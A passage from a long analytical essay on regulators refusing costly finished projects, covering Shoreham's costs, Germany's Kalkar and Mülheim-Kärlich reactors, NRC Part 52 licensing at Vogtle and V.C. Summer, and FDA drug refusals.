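LILCO's shareholders also went without dividends for five years, which the company valued at about $1 billion. This should not simply be added to the $1.4 billion, because money a company doesn't pay out in dividends still belongs to its shareholders. The deduction would have saved them roughly $265 million at the 34 percent federal corporate tax rate of the time. LILCO argued that the deduction was similar to the depreciation it could have claimed if the plant had run.

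Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* (1995) reported that customers would pay $14 billion over the life of the settlement: $4 billion for the plant and $10 billion as a return to LILCO. The return compensates LILCO for waiting to be repaid, like interest on a mortgage, so both amounts are part of the same debt. In 1994, the highest of the three years for which LILCO supplied figures, Shoreham accounted for 32 percent of the average customer's bill, or $424 for a household and $3,735 for a business. LILCO's rates that summer were the highest in the country, at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour against a national average of 9.3 cents.

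Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #74*, puts the cost of decommissioning at nearly $1 billion. This appears to be the $965 million total, but dismantling the plant cost less than a fifth of that. The Comptroller's largest item is $418 million in property taxes and payments in place of taxes. Local governments around Shoreham therefore kept collecting money from a plant that would never run, at the expense of LILCO's customers. A court also found that these governments had overtaxed the plant by $78 million between 1976 and 1983, and LILCO disputed later years. By 2011, Suffolk residents were paying a 2.5 percent charge on their electric bills to make up for the excess, according to the Long Island Press (2011).

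LIPA's takeover of LILCO in 1998 cut rates by about 20 percent, because a public authority pays less to borrow and is exempt from some taxes. This moved part of the cost to federal taxpayers, but customers still owed the debt. LIPA had debts equal to 230 percent of its assets at the time of the takeover and plans to reduce this to 70 percent by 2030.

### Was closing it a mistake?

Cordaro calls the closure an environmental, energy and economic disaster, and Davis also regards it as a loss. Their case has become stronger as concern about climate change has grown. Running at 70 percent of its 809-megawatt capacity, Shoreham would have produced about 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Generating that much from gas or oil emits very roughly 2 to 4 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. In *National Grid plans major upgrades for Long Island plants*, Harrington (November 2026) reported that fossil-fuel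 plants on the island once due for retirement may run for years to come.

Closing Shoreham cost customers the value of the electricity it would have produced, less the cost of running the plant, and made them pay for decommissioning decades earlier. The complaint that customers paid billions for nothing is accurate, but they would have had to pay for most of the construction even if the plant had opened. For the same reason, opponents were wrong to expect closure to spare customers the construction cost. The PSC could have moved more of that cost to shareholders whether or not the plant ran.

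In the early years the lost electricity was probably worth less than Davis's account suggests. When LIPA studied converting Shoreham to natural gas, both LILCO and the State Energy Office concluded that Long Island would not need more generating capacity before 2005. A working reactor's output would still have had some value, because it would have saved fuel at other plants.

The main reply is that the expected harm from an accident could have outweighed decades of electricity, if a serious accident was likely enough or an evacuation hopeless enough. The PSC's finding of costly management errors also gave residents reason to doubt that LILCO would run a reactor well. But the NRC had reviewed the plant for years and found that it met the standard of adequate protection. Seabrook, which opened under the same rule, has run since 1990 without an accident that required an evacuation. One plant's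 record is weak evidence about rare disasters, but it counts somewhat against the view that no such plant should have opened.

Refusing to run Shoreham was probably a mistake if LILCO, or a more competent operator, could have run it about as safely as other American reactors. The plant could have produced low-carbon power for decades. The resources used to build it were already gone, and LIPA had sold only about $873,000 worth of the plant's assets by April 1995. People who thought an accident on Long Island was much more likely, or much harder to escape, could reasonably conclude the opposite.

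LIPA dismantled Shoreham's reactor more than thirty years ago, so the state also can't reconsider and restart the plant. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants* (2026) describes an unprecedented effort to restart three other closed American plants as demand for electricity grows, especially from data centers.

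## Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich: refusals by a German state and the German courts

New York had to buy Shoreham because it had no power over the reactor's license, but West German states issued nuclear licenses themselves. In the 1980s, North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the last permits from a finished reactor at Kalkar until its backers abandoned it. A court shut down the reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich after about a year of commercial operation because of a mistake in its first permit. Each plant cost about 7 billion marks, or 3.6 billion euros at the later conversion rate.

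### Permission in pieces

German law let a builder apply for a series of partial permits, each covering one stage, such as the foundations, the cooling system or the storage of fuel. An authority can't sensibly approve foundations without some view of the reactor that will stand on them. Each permit therefore contained two decisions:

1. A final approval of the stage in question.
2. A provisional favorable judgment that the whole plant could meet the legal requirements for construction and operation.

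After the provisional judgment, the authority could refuse a later stage if the detailed designs were unsatisfactory or if new facts or new science changed the assessment, but not because it now took a stricter view of the same evidence. Whereas the AEC had left its definitive safety finding on Fermi 1 until the operating license, a German state repeated its favorable judgment of the whole plant with every permit. To refuse the last permit, it therefore had to explain what had changed since the previous one.

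This obstacle to refusal would exist even if the builder had spent nothing, but it grows along with sunk costs because each permit allows another stage of spending.

### Kalkar: the permits and the 1978 ruling

The reactor at Kalkar, the SNR-300, was a sodium-cooled fast breeder like Fermi 1, with an electrical output of about 300 megawatts. The fullest account is Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* (1992). Marth led the breeder project at the Karlsruhe nuclear research center from 1978 to 1989 and blames the state for the plant's end, so his judgments of the state's officials need more caution than his dates and sums.

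On December 18, 1972, the state issued the first partial permit, for the basic design and the reactor building up to ground level. Josef Maas, who owned a farm within a mile of the site, sued. In 1977 an appeals court in Münster suspended the case and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether parliament should have written more specific rules for breeder reactors.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The Act required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology," and the judges preferred this open wording to fixed rules that would soon be out of date. They held that the chance of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower where the consequences would be worse. But the Act did not require absolute certainty, and it left the executive to decide how much residual risk was acceptable.

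The judges also treated Kalkar as a prototype that would not commit Germany to using breeders on a large scale. They expected parliament to make that choice in the 1990s at the earliest, and said parliament would have to act if dangers became apparent. Like Justice Brennan in 1961, they relied on the later decision still being open.

Parliament created such a decision for the plant itself in December 1978, when it allowed construction to continue but reserved the right to decide on operation. It also set up a commission to advise it. The commission concluded that the reactor's risk was in the same range as that of ordinary reactors already running, and in September 1982 it voted 11 to 5 in favor of operation. Parliament lifted its reservation that December.

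By then the estimated cost had risen from 1.5 billion marks to 6.5 billion. Consultants attributed nearly half of the increase to rising prices during the delays. They traced much of the delay to the state's growing demands for proof that the plant could contain a hypothetical accident in which the core collapses and a surge of power releases explosive energy. They estimated that these demands had held up the building by two to three years and the cooling systems by another three to four.

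In May 1985 workers filled the reactor's main cooling system with sodium, which completed construction under the contracts. By then the state had issued at least 16 partial permits.

### Refusal by delay

The owners still needed permits to run the plant and to store the fuel there. In October 1985 Reimut Jochimsen, the state's economics minister, issued a permit for some remaining construction work and again judged the whole plant favorably. In mid-1986 he announced at a press conference that he could no longer make that judgment.

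Only nine months had passed, so Jochimsen needed new facts. He cited similarities between Kalkar and the reactor that had exploded at Chernobyl in April, doubts about the earlier accident calculations, and faults that had appeared during testing. In spring 1987 he said he intended to refuse the fuel permit, but the application was still pending when the project ended.

The federal government wanted the plant to run, and it could intervene because the states carry out nuclear law on the federation's behalf, as the legal scholar Badura explains in *Verfassungsrechtliche Fragen*. In April 1988 the federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, instructed Jochimsen to follow the federal view of the provisional judgment and of how far it bound the state. Töpfer also told him to accept the federal Reactor Safety Commission's findings on Chernobyl and to order no more expert reports on it. This removed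 one of the main new facts on which the state could base a refusal.

North Rhine-Westphalia sued, and in May 1990 the Constitutional Court rejected its case on every point. By Marth's account, the judges held that a state always deals with applicants and signs the permits, but the federation may take over the decision on substance whenever it chooses. The state must then obey unless the instruction is utterly irresponsible. The 1978 ruling had left the acceptable level of risk to the executive, and the 1990 ruling gave the federal government the final say over the states.

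The victory did not lead to a permit. State officials still ran the procedure, and Marth describes how they reopened settled questions and kept adding new ones. When the organization that had studied the core accident for years reached a clearly favorable conclusion in 1986, the ministry gave the work to a firm that needed almost a year to learn the subject. The owners reduced the pending application to cover only 1 or 2 percent of the construction work, hoping to get at least a renewed favorable judgment, but the state did not decide on the reduced application either.

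The earlier permits probably encouraged these tactics. A formal refusal would have needed reasons that could survive in court, and the state had repeatedly reached the opposite conclusion when it granted those permits. Delay gave the owners much less to challenge. They considered suing the state for failing to decide, but expected the case to take two or three years. Meanwhile they had to keep the sodium hot and circulating, because draining it or letting it freeze could have damaged the plant.

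Waiting cost 105 million marks a year, which the federal research ministry, three utilities and the manufacturer Siemens shared equally. On March 20, 1991, they agreed to stop paying, and the project ended.

### Safety, party politics or a lost purpose?

Jochimsen had some grounds for concern. About 200 kilograms of sodium had caught fire on the roof of the reactor building in November 1984, and the following August engineers found sodium seeping through cracked welds in storage tanks. Two critics had calculated that a core accident could release far more energy than the plant's designers had allowed for, but researchers at Karlsruhe attributed that result to modeling errors.

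Most of the official reviewers disagreed with Jochimsen. The Reactor Safety Commission found that Kalkar differed from Chernobyl in nearly every important part of its design. The head of TÜV Rheinland, the state's own main technical reviewer, wrote in August 1986 that there was no safety reason to prevent operation and that the remaining decision was political. Hans Bethe, who had testified about Fermi 1 and helped develop the original theory of the core accident, told the parliamentary commission in 1982 that his early paper had been "far too conservative" and that he had great confidence in the Karlsruhe group's conclusions. These reviewers were not all independent, since Karlsruhe had developed the breeder and the federal government was paying for much of it. But the state would have needed stronger evidence than it produced to show that so many of them were wrong.

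The Social Democrats (SPD), who governed North Rhine-Westphalia, rejected the operation of the Kalkar plant at a state party conference in October 1984, a year and a half before the Chernobyl accident. They had lost power nationally in 1982 and were moving away from nuclear energy. Chernobyl made their position more popular and gave the ministry a legal argument for it. *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*, a case brief by the legal education company Quimbee, instead dates the state's change of course to the accident.

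Friedhelm Farthmann's conduct is hard to reconcile with Staw's experiment. As the minister previously in charge, he had been responsible for about a dozen of Kalkar's permits, but he opposed the reactor once his party had turned against it. In 1985, as leader of the SPD in the state parliament, he called it a "hellfire" that nobody should light and said the state would, if necessary, keep litigating until the breeder died a gentle death.

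The state also had little money at stake. Marth does not list it among the plant's funders, whereas the federal government had contributed billions. Federal officials may have judged the plant's safety correctly, but they were also promoting the reactor, as the AEC was at Fermi 1.

The breeder had meanwhile lost most of its purpose. Its supporters had expected uranium to become scarce, but it stayed cheap. In 1973 the project had switched to a first core that was cheaper to run but no longer meant to breed more fuel than it used. A Swiss consultancy still advised in 1987 that the plant should start soon, because most of its research value would come from operation. A year later, the head of the utility Badenwerk and president of the German nuclear industry's association denied that the plant had any research value and refused to help pay for the wait.

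Three more years of waiting would have cost about 315 million marks, a reasonable price for a decent chance at a valuable plant. The partners declined to pay it, partly because they thought the state would never give in, but probably also because operating the plant no longer offered much benefit. German reunification had also given the federal government more urgent uses for its money. Party politics best explains why the state withheld the permits, and the reactor's lost purpose helps explain why its supporters stopped fighting for them.

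### Who paid for Kalkar

In April 1983 the partners agreed to divide the construction cost as follows, according to Marth.

| Source of money | Millions of marks |
|---|---|
| Federal research ministry | 3,162.5 |
| Investment grant | 572 |
| Belgium and the Netherlands | 940 |
| German utilities | 1,160 |
| The company that would operate the plant | 265.5 |
| Manufacturers | 300 |
| Loans | 100 |
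| Total | 6,500 |

Taxpayers in the three countries were to cover about 72 percent of the cost, if the investment grant is counted as public money. The years of waiting added more than 400 million marks, bringing the total close to the usually cited 7 billion.

In 1995 the owners sold the Kalkar site for about 2.5 million euros, less than a thousandth of what the plant had cost, to a Dutch investor who turned it into an amusement park.

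### Mülheim-Kärlich: the wrong plant on the permit

At Mülheim-Kärlich the state of Rhineland-Palatinate supported the reactor, and neighbors went to court to stop it. The utility RWE planned the plant in the Neuwied basin, which has some earthquake risk. Geological surveys found a fault beneath the planned site of the reactor building, so RWE decided to move the building about 70 meters and change how the main buildings were connected. But the state's first partial permit, issued in January 1975, still covered the old layout. The state approved the changes afterward without a new permit procedure, so neighbors had no formal opportunity to object to the plant RWE was actually building.

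RWE finished the reactor in 1986 and began commercial operation in August 1987. On September 9, 1988, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the first permit, and the plant shut down. The permit was defective because the state's provisional judgment that the whole plant was likely to meet the legal requirements concerned a layout that RWE had already abandoned. The state had therefore never properly judged the real plant as a whole before letting construction begin. The later permits could not make up for this, because they relied on the first.

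The judges did not find the reactor dangerous, and RWE had moved the building to make it safer. A regulator comparing only the costs and benefits of running the finished plant might well have let it keep running while the state corrected the paperwork. But German courts must annul an unlawful permit if it violates the rights of the person who sued, regardless of the money spent or the salvage value. Courts weigh the competing interests earlier, when a neighbor asks them to stop construction until the case is decided. Here they had let the work continue, and RWE built at the risk of losing the main case.

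The neighbors' procedural rights also carried unusual weight. In a 1979 decision about the same plant, the Constitutional Court had held that the rules of nuclear licensing help protect the constitutional rights to life and health. If a large enough investment could cure a breach of those rules, a builder could defeat almost any lawsuit by building quickly. The nuclear executive whom Arkes and Blumer quote was counting on that. Closing this loophole was expensive because the ruling came more than thirteen years after the permit, when the whole plant had been built.

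The state tried to repair the defect with a new first permit in 1990. A higher court annulled that one too, and in January 1998 the Federal Administrative Court agreed that the state had not investigated the earthquake risk thoroughly enough. This second defeat had more to do with safety than the first, though it did not establish that an earthquake would cause an accident.

### Compensation for Mülheim-Kärlich

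RWE sued Rhineland-Palatinate for damages because it had built the plant relying on a permit that the state should not have issued in that form. The dispute ended in June 2000 as part of an agreement between the federal government and the utilities to phase out nuclear power. RWE dropped its lawsuit and its application to restart the plant. In return, it could generate 107.25 billion kilowatt-hours more at other reactors than the agreement would otherwise have allowed.

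The agreement replaced a claim for money with permission to run other plants for longer. Rhineland-Palatinate, which had made the mistake, escaped the lawsuit, and the federal government paid nothing at the time. The people living near the other reactors took on some additional risk. The reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich had no further use, and the state's environment ministry approved its decommissioning in July 2004 in the *Genehmigung nach § 7 Abs. 3 des Atomgesetzes* (2004).

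Federal taxpayers later paid part of the cost. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament set fixed closing dates for Germany's remaining reactors, which left RWE unable to use all of its allowance. RWE complained to the Constitutional Court, which ruled on December 6, 2016, that the law had to provide some compensation for such losses. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay RWE 880 million euros for unused electricity allowances, or about 33 euros per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the full allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich would have been worth about 3.5 billion euros, nearly the original cost of the plant, though inflation and decades of lost interest make the two sums only roughly comparable. RWE bore the loss in the meantime, and its customers probably paid part of it through their electricity rates.

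## Vogtle: deciding on operation before construction

The owners of Seabrook and Shoreham finished their reactors before they knew whether they could run them. On April 18, 1989, three days before it licensed Shoreham, the NRC published rules that would spare future owners this uncertainty. The rules, known as Part 52, created the combined license, which the NRC issues before construction and which allows the owner to both build and operate a reactor. Two projects have since tested the reform. At Vogtle in Georgia, the owners completed two reactors about seven years late and at more than twice the original price. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina had the same kind of license for the same design, but abandoned construction in 2017.

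### How the combined license works

Under the older procedure, the NRC issued construction permits for incomplete designs and added requirements as the plans changed. Almost every American reactor was therefore unique, which made its safety harder to verify. The main court ruling on the reform, the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), describes the sequence that Part 52 offered instead:

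1. A manufacturer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design. The NRC does so by issuing a rule, after inviting public comment, and any number of plants can then use the design.
2. A company can obtain an early site permit, valid for up to 20 years, that settles whether a site is suitable.
3. The company applies for a combined license. The NRC holds a hearing on whatever the first two steps left open, such as whether the design fits the site. It also fixes a list of inspections, tests and analyses, with acceptance criteria that the finished plant must meet.
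4. After construction, the NRC checks whether the plant meets the criteria. If it does, the owner can load fuel.

The third step also covers most emergency planning, the issue that had held up Seabrook and Shoreham.

One criterion for the AP1000, the Westinghouse design at Vogtle, shows how the final check works. The heavy concrete structure around the reactor stands close to lighter buildings, and they could sway into each other in an earthquake, so the license requires a gap of at least 4 inches between them above ground level. The owner measures the gap and notifies the NRC that the plant meets the criterion. NRC staff review the notice and inspect some of the work themselves. They don't reconsider whether 4 inches is enough, because the NRC decided that when it certified the design.

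Some criteria are less simple. The Department of Energy wanted no hearing after construction, arguing that the NRC would only be reading off test results. Explaining the rule in the Federal Register, the NRC declined to assume, before it had gone through the process even once, that every finding would be "cut-and-dried."

### Protecting investors from a late refusal

The NRC said the reform's main aim was to make plants safer through standard designs, and its second was to decide issues early. But the part that most restricted the agency's later choices came from the industry's fear of being refused permission to operate a finished plant. The 1988 draft would have let opponents argue, after construction, that significant new information showed that the site or design needed to change. An industry group replied that "no one could seriously consider ordering a new plant" under such uncertainty.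 The final rule dropped this ground for a hearing. Utilities had made much the same complaint in 1954, and Shoreham had since become an expensive example of the problem.

The NRC wrote that Part 52 moved uncertainty to the beginning of the process rather than removing it. This also benefits the public, because a regulator deciding before construction has no sunk costs to consider and so applies the stricter of the two thresholds. Justice Douglas had wanted the AEC to settle safety before construction for a similar reason.

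The drawback is that the regulator must know enough about the design at the start. The NRC expected to require a full-scale prototype before certifying a reactor design that used a coolant other than ordinary water. Some of the AEC's advisers had wanted the same for Fermi 1. For water-cooled designs with new safety features, the NRC expected to rely on experience, smaller tests and analysis. The AP1000 is in the second group, so Vogtle's builders would be the first in the United States to find out what was missing from the drawings.

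Some critics of the reform wanted a full hearing at both stages. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, a citizens' group, argued that in a perfectly fair proceeding each side would have a 50 percent chance of winning. The NRC answered that, at those odds, two hearings on the same design would give a plant's opponents a 75 percent chance of stopping it (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). This is correct if the second hearing is as open as the first. But opponents of finished plants had never come close to winning half their cases, so they gave up much less, and the industry gained less, than the calculation implies.

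### New evidence after the license

Opponents could now ask for a hearing on whether a gap measured 4 inches, but had no right to a hearing on whether a newly discovered earthquake fault made 4 inches too small. Several groups sued. In November 1990, according to ELR's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1990), a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the limits on the final hearing and upheld the rest of the reform. The full court reheard the case and voted six to four in 1992 to restore the limits.

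The majority held that the Atomic Energy Act required a hearing but did not require the NRC to hear the same issue twice. The Supreme Court had often let agencies rely on earlier general findings, even under laws that required a decision in each case. Anyone with new evidence could still petition the NRC to change a license, and a court could review a refusal.

Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting, agreed that the NRC need not rehear old arguments, but she was concerned about evidence that nobody could have presented earlier. She quoted an example from a Senate hearing, in which the NRC certifies an untried design in 1991 and a utility decides ten years later to build it near Reno, Nevada. Residents can't contest the design when the utility applies for its license, because the NRC has already approved it. In 2006, with the plant under construction, new studies reveal a serious flaw. The residents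 still have no right to a hearing, because the plant matches its license.

Wald had the better argument about new evidence. The NRC can refuse a petition without taking testimony, so a court reviewing the refusal might have little evidence to consider. Events during construction can also matter a great deal, as the accident at Three Mile Island did for Seabrook. The majority's answer is stronger for questions the public had a real chance to argue the first time.

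Congress ended the legal dispute in October 1992 by writing the main features of Part 52 into the Energy Policy Act. To get a hearing after construction, an opponent must now show at the outset that the plant does not or will not meet a particular criterion, and explain how this would threaten adequate protection. The NRC can let the plant run while the hearing continues. The reform removed an occasion for refusing a finished plant, but the NRC can still order changes at any reactor, or shut it down, if adequate protection requires it.

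### Vogtle from license to operation

The commissioners approved combined licenses for Vogtle 3 and 4 in February 2012. Georgia Power, the largest owner, expected the reactors to start in 2016 and 2017, and the estimated cost to all the owners was about $14 billion.

The vote was four to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because the licenses did not commit the owners to the safety changes the NRC was planning after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Fukushima was the kind of new evidence Wald had worried about, and it came when the review was almost over. Environmental groups asked for a new hearing. The NRC refused, and the appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. The NRC meanwhile did act on the new evidence by ordering Vogtle and other American plants to prepare for a long loss of electrical power, but the groups never got a hearing on whether it had done enough.

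Settling the design in advance made later changes slow. In 2012 NRC inspectors found that steel reinforcing bars for the foundation of Vogtle 3 did not match the certified design. Southern Nuclear, which was responsible for the license, needed an amendment before workers could pour the concrete in March 2013. The NRC later approved well over 100 amendments for that reactor.

The licenses also let Southern Nuclear start building a changed feature while its request for an amendment was pending, if the NRC had no objection. As in the old two-step procedure, construction could come before approval, though on a smaller scale. If the NRC refused the amendment, the company had to undo the work.

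Westinghouse, the designer and main contractor, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017 because of its losses on Vogtle and Summer. Southern Nuclear took over managing construction. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that workers had installed some electrical cables for safety equipment too close together, and the company had to correct the spacing.

On July 29, 2022, Southern Nuclear submitted the last of the paperwork for Unit 3's 398 inspections, tests and analyses, according to Georgia Power's *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 3* (2022). Five days later, the head of the NRC's reactor office signed the two-sentence *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022). World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load* reports that the chief executive of Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, had told investors that the NRC would have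 nothing further to decide between this finding and fuel loading.

The company had been submitting notices throughout construction, so the speed of the finding is not a sign of carelessness. According to the Federal Register (2022), the finding was based mainly on the staff's inspections and its review of the company's notices. As at Byron, much of the evidence came from the company that needed permission. But the NRC had fixed the tests ten years earlier, so the company could not design them around the plant it had built, though it could ask for amendments.

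Vogtle 3 began commercial operation in July 2023 and Vogtle 4 in April 2024. The total cost was about $35 billion, including about $3.7 billion that Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, paid to be released from its obligations.

### V.C. Summer: the same license, no reactor

The NRC issued combined licenses for two AP1000 reactors at V.C. Summer in March 2012, a month after Vogtle's. South Carolina Electric & Gas owned 55 percent of the project, and Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility, owned the rest. On July 31, 2017, four months after the Westinghouse bankruptcy, the two utilities stopped work. They had spent about $9 billion, construction was less than 40 percent complete, and the estimated total cost had risen to around $25 billion.

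No regulator had refused the owners anything. The combined license had protected them from a late refusal, but that risk was never their main problem, just as it had not been in many of the earlier cancellations.

Customers of South Carolina Electric & Gas had already paid about $2 billion through nine rate increases, under a 2007 state law that let the company charge for financing the plant during construction. A later settlement required customers to pay another $2.3 billion over 20 years. The chief executive of the utility's parent company went to prison for misleading the public and regulators about the project's progress. The utility had reason to hide the delays because the law let it keep raising rates as long as the project appeared to be on course.

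This abandonment may not be final, since in late 2025 Santee Cooper chose the investment firm Brookfield for negotiations over finishing the reactors. As at Zwentendorf, the owners had never loaded fuel, so the reactors kept more of their salvage value.

### Amendments and state regulators

Because approval came early, the NRC never had to choose between licensing and scrapping a finished Vogtle. It still had to decide on amendments while the owners' costs were rising. In 2020, for example, Southern Nuclear found that part of a wall at Vogtle 3 stood less than the required 4 inches from the neighboring building, and it asked the NRC to accept the smaller gap. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League requested a hearing, arguing that the foundation was settling unevenly. A licensing board ruled that the group's arguments did not qualify for a hearing, and the NRC approved the change.

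The NRC had therefore changed the criterion to fit the building. That can be safe, since designers usually allow more room than their calculations require, and tearing out a sound wall would have been wasteful. But we would also expect a regulator under pressure to do this, so we can't tell from the approval alone which explanation is right. Refusing an amendment, however, costs the owner much less than refusing a license, because the owner can rebuild a wall or replace some cables and still use the rest of the plant. The NRC's objections to the foundation and the cables were probably easier to raise because they caused delay and expense without threatening the whole investment.

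The larger decision moved to Georgia's Public Service Commission, whose five elected members regulate Georgia Power's rates. In December 2017 they voted unanimously to continue construction, although their staff had testified that the plant was no longer economic for customers at the new cost estimate. The vote may not have reflected the sunk-cost fallacy, because the finished plant might still have been worth the remaining cost. Stopping would also have required the owners to repay their federally guaranteed loans early, and those guarantees totaled $8.3 billion.

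Finishing the plant cost far more than the commissioners expected. Estimates in 2017 put the total at up to about $25 billion, and the final figure was roughly $10 billion higher. A company that wants to continue has an incentive to underestimate the cost of finishing, just as the TVA had an incentive to treat its land at Tellico as sunk. In December 2023 the commissioners allowed Georgia Power to recover $7.56 billion of its construction costs from customers and left about $2.6 billion to its shareholders. Two commissioners lost their seats in November 2025 after a campaign about electricity bills.

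Georgia's commissioners were deciding about money rather than safety, which had been the NRC's decision. Separating the two decisions improved on the old system, because officials can properly weigh bills, jobs and exit costs when they aren't also judging whether a reactor is safe. But the reform did little to help them stop a project that had become too expensive.

### The return of the two-step route

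Several companies with new designs have gone back to the older procedure. In September 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for a small BWRX-300 reactor that the TVA plans to build at Clinch River, Tennessee (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). In November it issued another for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the third permit for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026). TerraPower chose the same route for a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. All of these plants will need a separate operating license.

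The main attraction is that a company can start with a preliminary design. A combined license requires a nearly final one, which is hard to produce for a reactor type that nobody has built commercially. The AEC had given its conditional approval at North Carolina State for much the same reason. Developers also saw at Vogtle how many amendments a builder may need once the NRC has fixed the details. The first permit can also come quickly now. The NRC (2026) reviewed the Clinch River application in 14 months.

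Federal policy also favors speed. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The first major change to reactor rules under the order came in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants can now use test data from demonstration reactors of the Energy and War Departments if they identify any differences that could affect safety. This could reduce surprises by giving reviewers evidence from a working reactor, which the reviewers of Fermi 1 lacked in 1956.

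Other changes reduce outside scrutiny. In March 2026 the NRC proposed faster hearings for contested licenses (Nuclear News, *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule*, 2026). In November it announced that its safety advisory committee, which had warned the AEC about Fermi 1, would concentrate on novel designs and other issues important to safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee would presumably still review a reactor as unusual as Fermi 1, but it could miss an unexpected problem in a design that looks familiar.

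The NRC made the broadest proposal in July 2026, in a package of more than 550 pages. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would tie the detail in a construction permit application more closely to what the NRC must find at that stage. For plants licensed under Part 52 or the newer Part 53 rules, the NRC would find it harder to impose design changes during construction, and owners would find it easier to make their own. The NRC cited Vogtle, saying that some of the changes there that needed its approval may not have mattered to safety.

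The proposal would also let companies build more before they have a permit. Under the existing rules, a company can clear and excavate a site but generally needs approval before it lays permanent foundations for the reactor. The proposal would restrict only work that could affect a safety function. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that a company could begin other construction as soon as the NRC formally accepted its application for review.

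A turbine hall is worth little without a reactor, so much of the money spent on it is sunk, even though the hall may have no bearing on the risk of a nuclear accident. TerraPower began building the non-nuclear part of its Wyoming plant in 2024, before it had a permit, much as PRDC had started spending before the AEC voted on Fermi 1. If the NRC adopts the proposal, more companies will have money at stake before its first decision, and that decision may rest on less detailed plans. The NRC would then have to settle more of the safety questions when it decides on the operating license, as happened at Fermi 1. In July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said he hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

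## New drugs: an agency that refuses after costly trials

The NRC hardly ever refused a finished reactor, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turns down new drugs every year, after their makers have paid for years of trials. Once a company has permission to test a drug on people, it usually runs three phases of trials, from small ones that check for toxic effects to large ones that test whether the drug works. If the results are good enough, the company applies to sell the drug. When the FDA declines an application, it sends a complete response letter that lists the problems.

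### How often the FDA refuses

The FDA's drug center approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 39 of them (85 percent) on the first review, according to the agency's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The 85 percent counts only approved drugs, so it excludes those still waiting after a refusal. The center also sent 19 refusal letters for 18 novel drugs that year. It therefore refused at most about a third of the novel drugs it reviewed for the first time (18 of 57, if all 18 were first refusals).

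Other counts are somewhat higher. The consulting firm Avalere Health found that 37 percent of drugs and biologics received a refusal letter in the 2018–2022 funding cycle, according to RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*. A study published in JAMA in 2014 put first-review approvals at about 50 percent for 2000 to 2012. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2026 Tracker* (2026) compares that with a newer figure of 87 percent for 2013 to 2023 and calls the change a substantial improvement. But the newer study may have counted only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

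Many refusals are temporary. Seven of the drugs approved in 2025 needed more than one review. In the JAMA study, the FDA initially refused 151 drugs and later approved 71 of them, after a median delay of about 14 months. The other 80 were still unapproved when the study ended.

An agency usually refuses a drug because of gaps in the evidence. *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, a review article about an antipsychotic drug, summarizes the main reasons. In 15.9 percent of cases the right dose was uncertain, and in 13.2 percent the trials measured an outcome that did not reflect a meaningful benefit to patients. In other cases, the results were inconsistent or the drug did worse than existing treatment.

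Until 2025, outsiders usually had to rely on the company's own description of a refusal. That summer the FDA published 200 old rejection letters, and in September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly. Many were heavily redacted, as BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reported. The FDA paused publication in April 2026 after a citizen petition and resumed in July. By mid-August it had published 458 letters, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letters Dataset* (2026).

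The FDA refuses only a small share of the drugs that fail. About 10 percent of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Companies drop most of the others after disappointing results, partly because they expect a refusal. The FDA therefore sees mainly the stronger candidates, and it still turns many of them down. A company can often stop after a small trial, before it pays for a large one, whereas a utility gets no comparable early result from a half-built reactor.

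### What a refused drug has cost

Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug range from about $150 million to $2.8 billion, mainly because researchers count different things. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, studied 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. They multiplied the months patients spent in each drug's trials by an average cost per patient-month. They then added the cost of capital (the return investors could have earned elsewhere) and a share of the spending on failed drugs. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, made similar adjustments.

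| Estimate | Direct cost | With cost of capital and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mulcahy and colleagues, median | $150 million | $708 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, mean | $369 million | $1.31 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, mean | $173 million | $879 million |

A well-known estimate of $2.56 billion, by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, also includes failures and the cost of capital, as *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* explains.

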